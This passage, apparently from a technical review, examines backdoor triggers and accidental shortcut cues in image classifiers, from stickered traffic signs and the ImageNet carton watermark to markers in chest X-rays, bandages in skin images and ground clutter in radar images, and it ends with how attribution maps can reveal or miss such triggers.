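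Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network that were active only when the sticker was present. The sticker did not change the activity of the other neurons. They then reused the convolutional layers of a backdoored network in a classifier for Swedish signs and trained new final layers on unmarked signs only. The sticker lowered this classifier's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while the accuracy of a classifier built from the ordinary network fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. When they amplified the inputs to the three groups twentyfold before training the new layers, accuracy fell further, to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on unmarked signs. This is evidence that the neurons influence the classifier's answer as well as respond to the sticker.

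### Why the label on the stickered signs matters

Suppose a team has 1,000 images of stop signs and 1,000 of speed-limit signs. In the correct-label case, every stop sign has a yellow sticker and the label "stop", and no speed-limit sign has a sticker. A classifier can get all 2,000 training images right by using the sticker alone, so also learning the octagon and the word STOP would not reduce its training errors.

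In the wrong-label case, all 2,000 original signs are unmarked and correctly labelled, but someone adds stickered copies of 100 stop signs with the label "speed limit". A rule that uses only the sticker gets the 100 copies right but has to give every unmarked sign the same answer, which is wrong for half of them. This rule is right on 1,100 of the 2,100 images, or 52%. A rule that uses only the sign is right on 2,000, or 95%. To get every image right, the classifier has to use the sign when there is no sticker and answer "speed limit" when there is one.

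The table shows constructed results for classifiers that have learned these rules, with a few errors added.

| Test images (100 of each, constructed figures) | Correct-label case: answers "stop" / "speed limit" | Wrong-label case: answers "stop" / "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs without the sticker | 4 / 96 | 97 / 3 |
| Stop signs with the sticker | 99 / 1 | 4 / 96 |
| Speed-limit signs without the sticker | 2 / 98 | 2 / 98 |
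| Speed-limit signs with the sticker | 95 / 5 | 1 / 99 |

On signs without the sticker, the first classifier is right 51% of the time and the second 97.5%. The second still recognises unmarked stop signs because its training data included 1,000 of them, while the first classifier's included none. The theory suggested that even one such exception could change the solution training reaches, though in experiments a handful has made little difference.

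The sticker is also needed to predict the false label, because it is the only difference between each stickered copy and an unmarked stop sign in the training set. Training therefore strongly favours learning the trigger in both cases.

A trigger's effect can depend on the object it marks. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues labelled each digit that had a bright mark in the corner as the next digit, so a marked 3 became a "4". The network gave the shifted answer for more than 99% of marked test digits, which required recognising both the digit and the mark. Its error rate on unmarked digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an ordinary network.

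### Thirty images of the same physical sign

Triggers can get into sign collections without tampering. A sign that appears in many training images may have a smear of dirt or an old sticker on it, and how much this matters depends on how the developers divide the images. To build the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), for example, Stallkamp et al. (2011) filmed signs from a car and cut them out of the video. They call the sequence of images from one physical sign a track, and the collection contains only one track for each sign. They compiled the benchmark from about 133,000 images of 2,416 signs.

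Each training track has 30 images, according to the *GTSRB dataset* page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe an extended version with 51,840 images in 43 classes. At 30 images per sign, that would be only 1,728 physical signs, an average of about 40 per class.

Anything on or behind a sign can recur throughout its track. If a developer ignored the tracks and put a random quarter of the images in the test set, the chance that all 30 images of a given sign would end up in the training set is 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. Almost every sign would therefore appear in both sets, typically with about 22 or 23 images for training and 7 or 8 for testing. A classifier that had learned to associate a smear on one sign with "50 km/h" would score well on test images of that sign, although the smear wouldn't help it recognise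 other 50 km/h signs.

In a class with 40 physical signs, a smear on one sign has only 2.5% coverage. The classifier still has to recognise the other 39 signs by other features, so the smear should mainly inflate the test score rather than stop the classifier from recognising the class. That failure is a greater risk for rare signs. If a class has only three physical signs and two have similar stickers, coverage is two thirds.

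The remedy is to put all images of the same physical sign in either the training set or the test set. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), the official GTSRB split is random but takes account of class and track, with 75% of the images for training. Developers who set aside some of the training images to choose settings have to keep each sign's images together too, which is easy because INI groups the training images by track.

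Other collections follow the same principle. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes the DFG dataset, which has 6,957 images with 13,239 annotated signs in 200 categories. Its makers randomly split the images into a training set of 5,254 and a test set of 1,703, but kept all images of each physical sign in the same set.

A developer could train the same network on both kinds of split and compare the test scores. The gap would measure how much repeated signs inflate the score, but not how much of that is due to dirt or stickers. Neighbouring frames also share the sign's angle and lighting, so the classifier may recognise a test image because the whole image closely resembles one from training.

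Splitting by sign cannot expose a cue that many signs of one class share. If a road authority put the same inventory sticker on all its stop signs, the sticker would appear in both the training and test sets. Separating regions may help. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines several sources into a collection of about 975,000 images, plus augmented copies that stay in the same set as their originals. For tests on a collection from one region, it excludes images of that region from the training data, including those from other sources. A sticker used only in the training regions would then be absent from the test images, and a classifier that relied on it would score lower.

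### Synthetic signs and the scenery behind them

Researchers who use computer-generated images can choose which cues accompany a class. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 conference paper posted online in December 2025, describes 105,500 such images, 500 for each of 211 types of German sign. A neural network trained on more than 200 worn signs gave each generated sign its own surface, with faded colours, dirt and the remains of stickers.

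This network worked on patches of a sign without regard to the sign's type, which largely removes any link between sign type and kind of damage. The images therefore have realistic dirt, but the same smear does not recur through a track of 30 images as it does in GTSRB.

A network trained on these images classified 98.3% of real GTSRB test images correctly, compared with 99.9% for one trained on GTSRB itself. A network trained on CATERED, an older synthetic collection, classified only 76.4% correctly. Sielemann and colleagues think the more realistic surfaces probably explain the improvement over CATERED, but the two synthetic collections also differ in other ways.

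The 98.3% score is good evidence that classifiers can learn to recognise real signs without any recurring dirt, although the researchers tested the network on stored photographs taken on real roads, not in a car. The score does not show whether networks trained on GTSRB depend on dirt. Such a network scored 89.4% on the synthetic signs, but any of the many differences between the synthetic and GTSRB images could have caused the drop.

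The same group used its image generator to study the background, a cue that occurs naturally in real image collections. Deer warning signs, for example, usually stand in the countryside, and signs warning of children usually stand in towns. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), Sielemann, Barner and colleagues generated two versions of a set of training and test images covering 82 types of sign. One version placed each sign in the surroundings where German traffic rules make it most likely, which for some types could be either town or countryside. The other used random surroundings. They made both versions with three levels of variation in the camera angle.

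The table gives the average accuracy of the larger of two modern convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-Small) over three runs.

| Camera variation | Training surroundings | Test with likely surroundings | Test with random surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Likely | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| None | Random | 99.88% | 99.83% |
| Medium | Likely | 99.85% | 99.81% |
| Medium | Random | 99.84% | 99.84% |
| High | Likely | 99.35% | 99.30% |
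| High | Random | 99.34% | 99.38% |

With no camera variation, the network trained on likely surroundings lost 0.09 percentage points when the surroundings became random. The network trained on random surroundings lost 0.05 points from the same change, so the link between sign and scenery accounts for only about 0.04 points. The same calculation gives 0.04 points for medium camera variation and 0.09 for high, so natural scenery made a consistent but tiny difference in these experiments.

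The scenery could not have replaced the sign, because "town" and "countryside" cannot distinguish 82 classes. A network that used the scenery still had to learn to tell apart the many signs within each group, much as the networks in Du's experiments still learned what the digit did not determine. Random surroundings also match the likely ones about half the time, so this test is milder than a full swap. A class-specific background, such as the same tunnel behind every sign of one type, could have a much larger effect.

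Sielemann and colleagues also used two methods that estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's answer. For the same network with no camera variation, Kernel SHAP attributed 63% of the positive contributions to the sign itself after training with likely surroundings and 66% after training with random ones. GradCAM gave the opposite order, with 59% after training with likely surroundings and 55% after training with random ones. Most comparisons across the three types of network showed more use of the background after training with likely surroundings, but the differences were often small.

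A network can use the background without relying on it as a shortcut. When the researchers trained networks on signs of only one shape, the sign's share of the contributions rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. They suggest that a network that has to distinguish circles, triangles and rectangles uses the background to find the sign's outline. The study used only synthetic images, so it does not show how often scenery misleads a classifier on a road.

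### A coloured rectangle for every class

A small coloured mark can identify a class exactly, unlike a town or countryside setting. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attack logics, not outputs*, using GTSRB images with correct labels. They resized the images to 64 by 64 pixels and added a 5 by 5 pixel square at a fixed position on the left. Each of the 43 classes had its own colour, so every class had its own trigger.

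The table compares F1 scores on the original data after ordinary training and after training on marked images. The F1 score combines the share of a class's images that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Network | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with class-coloured rectangles |
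|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 |
| VGG-16 (already trained on ImageNet) | 0.880 | 0.689 |

Four of the five networks became much worse at recognising signs, and the vision transformer lost most of its ability to do so. In BadNets, by contrast, a sticker with a wrong label lowered overall accuracy on unmarked US signs by at most 3.6 points. The two studies used different networks, images and measures, so the sizes of the drops cannot be compared directly, but their directions fit the worked example.

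M3, a simple convolutional network designed for handwritten digits, was unaffected by the rectangles. Dankworth and colleagues rotated, shifted and cropped the training images at random, which could have made the rectangle's position less consistent or removed it from some images. The other networks were trained with the same augmentation, so this cannot by itself explain why M3 was different. The result is a reason not to assume that a network will always rely on a perfectly predictive trigger.

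The rectangles were in the image files, not on physical signs. They stayed in one place in the picture, whereas a sticker on a sign changes size and position as a car approaches.

### Recombining shape, colour and symbol

Dankworth and colleagues then tried to repair the networks by comparing their answers with rules about what signs look like. Under one rule, an image shows a stop sign exactly when it has an octagonal shape, a red surface and the word STOP. To apply such rules, they needed to know whether a network's internal activity indicated each feature separately.

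In Germany, the octagon and the word STOP always occur together on real signs, so an octagon detector trained on them might respond only to the lettering. Dankworth and colleagues therefore generated 7,227 images of signs that freely combine shapes, colours and symbols against random backgrounds, including blue diamond-shaped stop signs and yellow triangular 100 km/h speed limit signs. All shapes appear equally often, as do all colours, and every symbol appears at least 15 times.

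They used these images to train linear detectors for the separate features on the activity of a network's intermediate layers, without changing the network itself. The repair then had three steps:

1. For a training image, a program searched for a small change that made the network's answer violate a rule. For example, the detectors might still indicate a red octagon with the word STOP while the network no longer answered "stop sign".
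2. The researchers mixed the changed images with an equal number of clean ones.
3. They continued training the network on the mixture, keeping the detectors fixed.

To score a rule that combines several features, the researchers used the lowest of the detectors' scores. If the scores for octagon, red and STOP are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the combined score is 0.8. The program can then raise or lower this score by adjusting pixels.

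They compared the method with standard adversarial retraining, which ignores the rules and uses changes that make the network give a wrong label. As a control, they ran the rule-based search in reverse, looking for changes that made the answers comply better with the rules.

| Network trained with rectangles | F1 before repair | Standard adversarial retraining | Retraining on rule-breaking changes | Retraining on rule-following changes (control) |
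|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

All three kinds of retraining restored most of the lost performance. Dankworth and colleagues conclude that the rule-breaking changes remove such biases better than standard ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the advantage was at most 0.020 and two networks showed none. The difference was larger than the usual variation between runs only for the vision transformer. The control did about as well as the standard method even though its changes went in the wrong direction, so the rules cannot explain most of the recovery.

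A simpler explanation is that the changes disrupted the rectangles. Each colour value could change by up to 0.3, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. That is nearly ten times the limit in most of the experiments with faint patterns, and could be enough to bring one rectangle's colour close to that of another class. Such images kept their correct labels, so training on them would have penalised a network for relying on the colour.

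The clean half of the mixture could also have produced much of the improvement. The paper does not make clear whether those images had rectangles. If they did not, the networks saw thousands of unmarked signs with correct labels during the repair, which might have been enough without any adversarial changes. Retraining on the clean images alone would show how much the changes contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra training itself, since standard retraining raised VGG-16 from 0.880 to 0.990 on the ordinary version of GTSRB, which had no added trigger to unlearn.

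A network can agree with the rules and still use a trigger. If the detectors never indicate an octagon, for example, the network cannot break the rule "a red octagon with the word STOP is a stop sign". Dankworth and colleagues therefore rely on F1 scores instead. The detectors can also stop working after retraining. On the ordinary version of GTSRB, the F1 score of the circle detector for VGG-16 fell from 1 to 0.463 after the rule-based method, so the detector was no longer a reliable test of whether the network had information about circles.

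Researchers could test the finished classifier more directly by giving it the recombined signs. They could show it a blue diamond with the word STOP, with and without the coloured rectangle, to see whether it follows the symbol, the shape or the mark when these point to different signs. They could also print some of the signs and film them from a car, which would extend the test beyond image files.

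## Accidental triggers in real image collections

An accidental trigger can go unnoticed. Even when someone notices it, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the images, such as the hospital, scanner or website they came from.

### A watermark on photographs of cartons

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class, which covers cardboard boxes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. The text names carton factories or people to contact there, so the images are probably product photographs from the web. The watermark lies on top of the box, so a map of the regions that influenced the network's answer highlights much the same area whether the network uses the box or the watermark. This may be why earlier researchers missed the watermark.

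None of the 50 carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, has the watermark. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if only a tenth of all carton photographs had the watermark, a random draw of 50 would include none of them about one time in 200. ResNet-50 recognises 48% of these cartons without the trigger, compared with 76% of images across all classes. The gap is consistent with the network depending on the watermark, but cartons may also be harder to recognise than most objects.

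Li and colleagues therefore overlaid half-transparent Chinese characters on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, to 88%. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the text must have caused the rise.

The text raised the probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" by an average of 7.6 percentage points across images of all classes, but by 42 points on images of actual cartons. The network evidently combined the text with the box's appearance.

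The test does not show how well ResNet-50 would recognise plain cartons if it had never seen the watermark in training. Finding out would require removing the watermarks from the training photographs and retraining the network. Li and colleagues point out that erasing them would require marking their outlines in each image. Discarding the watermarked photographs would be easier once someone had found them, but many come from Chinese shopping sites, so the classifier might then do worse on images from China.

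### Errors that have nothing to do with cartons

The overlay lowered ResNet-50's accuracy across all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models Li and colleagues compared was 10.7 points. These are the paper's most prominent figures, but they mix two effects. Text across the middle of a photograph may make a network predict "carton", or it may make the object harder to recognise.

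If the carton shortcut had caused all of ResNet-50's new errors, the share of images classified as cartons would have risen by about 27 points. The average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The two measures are not equivalent, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model gave most of the newly misclassified images other labels.

Results for ResNet-50 with other overlays support this reading.

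| Text on the image | Change in accuracy, all classes | Change in accuracy, cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, the word for "shortcut" three times | −26.6 points | +40 points |
| Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
| Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, the letters a to l | −5.5 | +4 |

Arabic text lowered overall accuracy nearly three times as much as Japanese text did, yet it raised accuracy on cartons far less. The general loss of accuracy is therefore at least partly separate from the tendency to predict "carton". Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. The carton figures support the narrower claim that resemblance to dense Chinese characters matters but the exact words don't. They also report stronger dependence when the text looks more like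 the original watermark.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and other companions

The carton watermark is one of many accidental cues in ImageNet. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes and found 322 such cues in 230 of them. Most of their examples are ordinary objects or scenery rather than added marks: bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and water jets for fireboats.

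"Spurious Features Everywhere" calls a cue harmful if it can produce the class label when the object is absent. The researchers tested for this with real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Four different networks classified pictures of bird feeders as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The pictures with bees are in effect a swap test, and the networks' label matched the cue instead of the object.

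The networks probably still recognise hummingbirds without feeders, though these photographs do not test that. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. In the remaining 70% or so, the networks can use only other features, mostly the bird itself. Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish a network that has learned only the accidental cue from one that has learned both the object and the cue. As an example of the opposite failure, they cite a classifier that misses a cow on a beach because the usual grass is absent.

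A cue shared by two classes can cause misclassification if it is more common in one of them, even when every label is correct. Water jets, for example, appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks classify many fountains as fireboats.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues to make a test set called Spurious ImageNet. They included a photograph only if at least two of four networks had mislabelled it. The set is useful for comparing networks, but because of this selection it cannot be used to estimate how often a cue such as a bird feeder misleads a network in ordinary use.

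### Side markers in chest X-rays

Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different styles of marker. The style can indicate a disease if the images of sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals.

Accidental triggers appeared in 2020, when several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled a training collection like theirs. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Every consistent difference between the sources, including the style of the side markers and the arrows drawn on some of the published images, was therefore correlated with the label.

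A network trained on this collection did well on held-out images from the same sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain, it lost half of its performance. DeGrave and colleagues checked several explanations that did not involve shortcuts:

- Simpler models showed the same gap, so the complexity of the network was not the cause.
- The gap remained when they trained the network to detect only COVID-19, instead of COVID-19 and 14 other categories at once.
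- Many positive labels in the Spanish collection came from laboratory tests, so some of those X-rays might have shown no visible disease. The gap remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The marker style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size changed the output significantly less. The network also gave higher odds when they moved the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, which imitated a difference in how the two sources positioned patients.

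The swap is good evidence that the markers influence the answer. However, it measured a change in odds, not in accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance was due to the markers rather than to positioning or other differences.

Taking both groups of patients from one region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network on Spanish images only, and it also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere. The positive images came from a wider range of hospitals than the negative ones, and from a different period.

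Good results at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If one of these is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can rely on it and still score well at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the half that was lost at new hospitals, but they inferred from the available cues that shortcuts also explain part of the rest.

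More careful data collection may remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of cue. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. These tests cover only the cues the networks were trained to detect, so a collection could pass them and still have a different marker for each diagnosis.

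### When the hospital itself predicts the disease

A marker can also predict a disease because it identifies a hospital where the disease is common. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

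They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the combined images from Mount Sinai and NIH, a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
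|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | not given | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | not given | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.815 in Indiana. Most of the apparent drop in pneumonia recognition arises because the network could score higher on the combined set by telling the two hospitals apart. Within Mount Sinai and NIH separately, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

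To test the role of the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied the pneumonia rate at each of two hospitals while changing little else. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. In one group both hospitals had the same rate, and in others the rate was about ten times as high at one hospital as at the other. Training on unequal rates improved performance on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. The network trained on equal rates performed about equally well on both sets of images.

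This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because the scanners and sources stayed the same while the link between hospital and disease changed. But it does not isolate the effect of the side marker. A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. The markers were particularly informative, but many other parts of the image also indicated the hospital, so covering the marker would probably have left the network with other clues. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully assess which other factors contributed.

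Collecting more data does not necessarily help, as the theory suggested. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes this point about patient positioning and text annotations. It also cites a review from a year after the start of the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable models for COVID-19 imaging. The failures described here occurred in research models and do not indicate the error rates of products in use.

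### Ink and bandages beside skin lesions

In photographs of skin, accidental triggers can come from medical care. A doctor may outline a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before removing it, so ink can appear beside the more dangerous-looking moles. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier study of a network that distinguished benign moles from melanomas. The network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings on the skin beside them, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it classified as benign, fell significantly. These false alarms don't show whether the network would miss a melanoma that had no ink.

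Coloured bandages can lead a classifier to make the more dangerous error of calling a malignant lesion benign. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained two standard networks on skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Bandages appeared in 50% of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The researchers tested the networks on equal numbers of benign and malignant lesions, with and without bandages.

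| Network | Malignant lesions with a bandage | Average of all four groups | Average of the other three groups (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 71.6% | 84.3% |

Both networks classified most malignant lesions with bandages as benign. The high average for the other groups suggests that the networks could usually recognise lesions without bandages, which fits the training data, since half of the benign lesions had none. Like the backdoored sign classifiers, these networks fail mainly when the trigger appears on the wrong class. The bandages could also have caused errors by hiding part of a lesion. Adding bandages to benign lesions that had none would help separate the two effects, because a network that had learned the shortcut should become more likely to call them benign.

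### The ground around vehicles in radar images

A cue can also be in the background around the object, with no visible mark. For over 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle classifiers on MSTAR, a public collection of images of ten military vehicles taken with synthetic aperture radar, which forms images of the ground from radar echoes. The training and test images share the same ground clutter, the radar echoes from the soil and plants around each vehicle.

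In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the central 96 by 96 pixels from 128 by 128 pixel images, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the removed vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same type of network scored 99.1% on whole images and 98.5% on images showing only the central 64 by 64 pixels.

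Shaya trained a separate network on each kind of image, so these figures show how much information each region contains, but not which regions a network trained on whole images uses. Belloni and colleagues investigated the latter in a 2021 experiment that Shaya summarises. Removing the clutter from the test images lowered an already trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and covering the vehicle lowered it to 27%.

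The 98.5% shows that the vehicle alone contains enough information for high accuracy, so the fall to 33% reflects what that classifier had learned. Part of the fall may be due to the blank area, which did not appear in training. Replacing the ground with other ground avoids this problem. Shaya, Geng and colleagues report that when they did this, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, still a large drop but much smaller than the one caused by blanking.

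A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle recorded in five kinds of surroundings. A network still identified the vehicle type 63.3% of the time when the vehicle was removed from the image, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blank square probably explains little of this, because a network that received only the position scored 5.2%. However, the standard split assigns images to training and test sets at random, so nearly identical views of the same vehicle can appear in both. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from recognising a particular spot on the ground, as with repeated photographs of one traffic sign.

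Shaya also trained networks on images from sandy and bare ground and tested them in factory, urban and woodland settings.

| Visible part of the image | Accuracy on held-out images from the training surroundings | Accuracy in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background improved accuracy in new surroundings by 8 points, so the background caused some of the errors of the network trained on whole images. But accuracy still fell by about 64 points for the network that was given only the square around the vehicle, so the visible background explains only a small part of the 74-point drop for whole images.

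The true share may be larger, because the square still contained ground. It measured 80 by 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so roughly two thirds of a typical square lay outside the box. A tighter outline would remove more background but might also cut off the vehicle's radar shadow, which can help identify it. The angle of view and the radar reflections between a vehicle and nearby objects may also differ from place to place, and removing the background cannot undo these differences.

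### Models trained on larger collections

A larger collection might break an accidental link, since it should contain more cartons without watermarks and more bird feeders without hummingbirds. The watermark test, which included several CLIP models, shows some improvement. These models learn from pictures and captions on the web and can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without further training on ImageNet.

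| Model | Training images | Change in accuracy with watermark, all classes | Change in average probability of "carton", all classes | Change in accuracy, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 points | +7.56 points | +40 points |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | ImageNet | −6.2 | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI's web collection | −4.4 | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +0.03 | +12 |
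| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +0.03 | +16 |

The vision transformer trained on ImageNet lost far less overall accuracy than ResNet-50, but the watermark helped it recognise cartons almost as much as it helped ResNet-50. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would think the transformer had largely avoided the shortcut. The watermark helped the CLIP models less with cartons. Li and colleagues suggest that it still helped them because LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, also contains cartons with watermarks.

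The evidence about CLIP is thin. With 50 cartons in the validation set, a gain of 12 points is a net change of six photographs. On a second test set with only ten cartons, the two smaller CLIP models did not improve and the largest classified three more photographs correctly. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results do not show how the vision-language models of 2026 respond to such a watermark.

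Spurious ImageNet covers many more cues. Neuhaus and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well a network separates real members of a class from photographs that contain only the cue. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, scored 0.803 after training on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. A vision transformer improved from 0.850 to 0.917. ImageNet-21k has classes for some of the cues themselves, such as bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards a network for telling them apart from hummingbirds and koalas. Networks first trained on billions of captioned images did no better than those first trained on ImageNet-21k. Two examples based on CLIP scored 0.879 and 0.912.

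Specialised training on radar images increased one network's use of the background. The network, SARATR-X, was first trained by its developers to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya then trained it on the vehicle images with the vehicles removed. It identified 79.2% of the missing vehicles in MSTAR and 67.5% in ATRNet-STAR, while a network first trained on ordinary photographs identified 73.3% and 63.3%. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images.

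Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that learning to fill in missing parts of radar images teaches a network to represent the texture of the ground. Most of an image is ground, so a network has to learn that texture in detail to reconstruct the image well. If this explanation is right, adding more radar images of the same kind would make the background easier for the network to use. The network would learn to ignore the background only if the images showed each type of vehicle on many kinds of ground.

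## What inspection of the trained model shows

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing images and recording how a classifier's output changes. Researchers can only run such tests once they have a possible trigger in mind, because they can't remove a trigger without knowing what it is. They have therefore also looked for triggers by examining trained networks, most often with attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image influenced the network's output. If the map of a stop sign is bright at the yellow square in the corner and dark on the octagon, the square may be a trigger.

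### How a map can point to a trigger or miss it

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient of a label's score, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline, often an all-black image, and divides the difference in their scores among the pixels.

Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients can disagree about an unmarked image, even for the linear classifier with two features. At a trigger strength of 3, its weights on the trigger and the shape are in the ratio 3 to 2. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so a gradient map gives the trigger 3 and the shape 2 for every image, with or without a square. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline has a neutral shape and no square, an unmarked stop sign gets 0 for the trigger and 2 for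 the shape. The Integrated Gradients map then highlights only the shape, although the classifier misses the sign because the square is absent.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which every car image had a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner and no cat image did. On marked test images, the peak of a gradient-based map fell on the marker 96% of the time, and the peak of a GradCAM map did so every time. On unmarked images, the peak still fell on the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient-based map and 92% of the time for GradCAM.

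### Maps that highlight marks the network does not use

In the best-known success of attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered a photographer's tag on pictures of horses in 2019. But a map might highlight a tag because it has sharp edges, whether or not the network uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. They made three training collections: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The table gives each network's AUC for telling dogs from cats.

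| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each class | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Only the first network had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. Its accuracy fell more when the watermark appeared as often on cats as on dogs than when it was removed.

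The maps hardly differed between the three kinds of network. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while its link with the label during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. They also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, which does not change what the picture shows.

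A bright spot over a visible mark is weak evidence that the network depends on the mark, because sharp edges can brighten the map by themselves. The textbook's results on unmarked images are more persuasive, because an empty corner has no such edges. Clark and colleagues found no comparable concentration in their unmarked images, perhaps because their watermark predicted the label much less reliably. Anyone who uses a map as evidence should at least compare it with the map of a network trained without the trigger.

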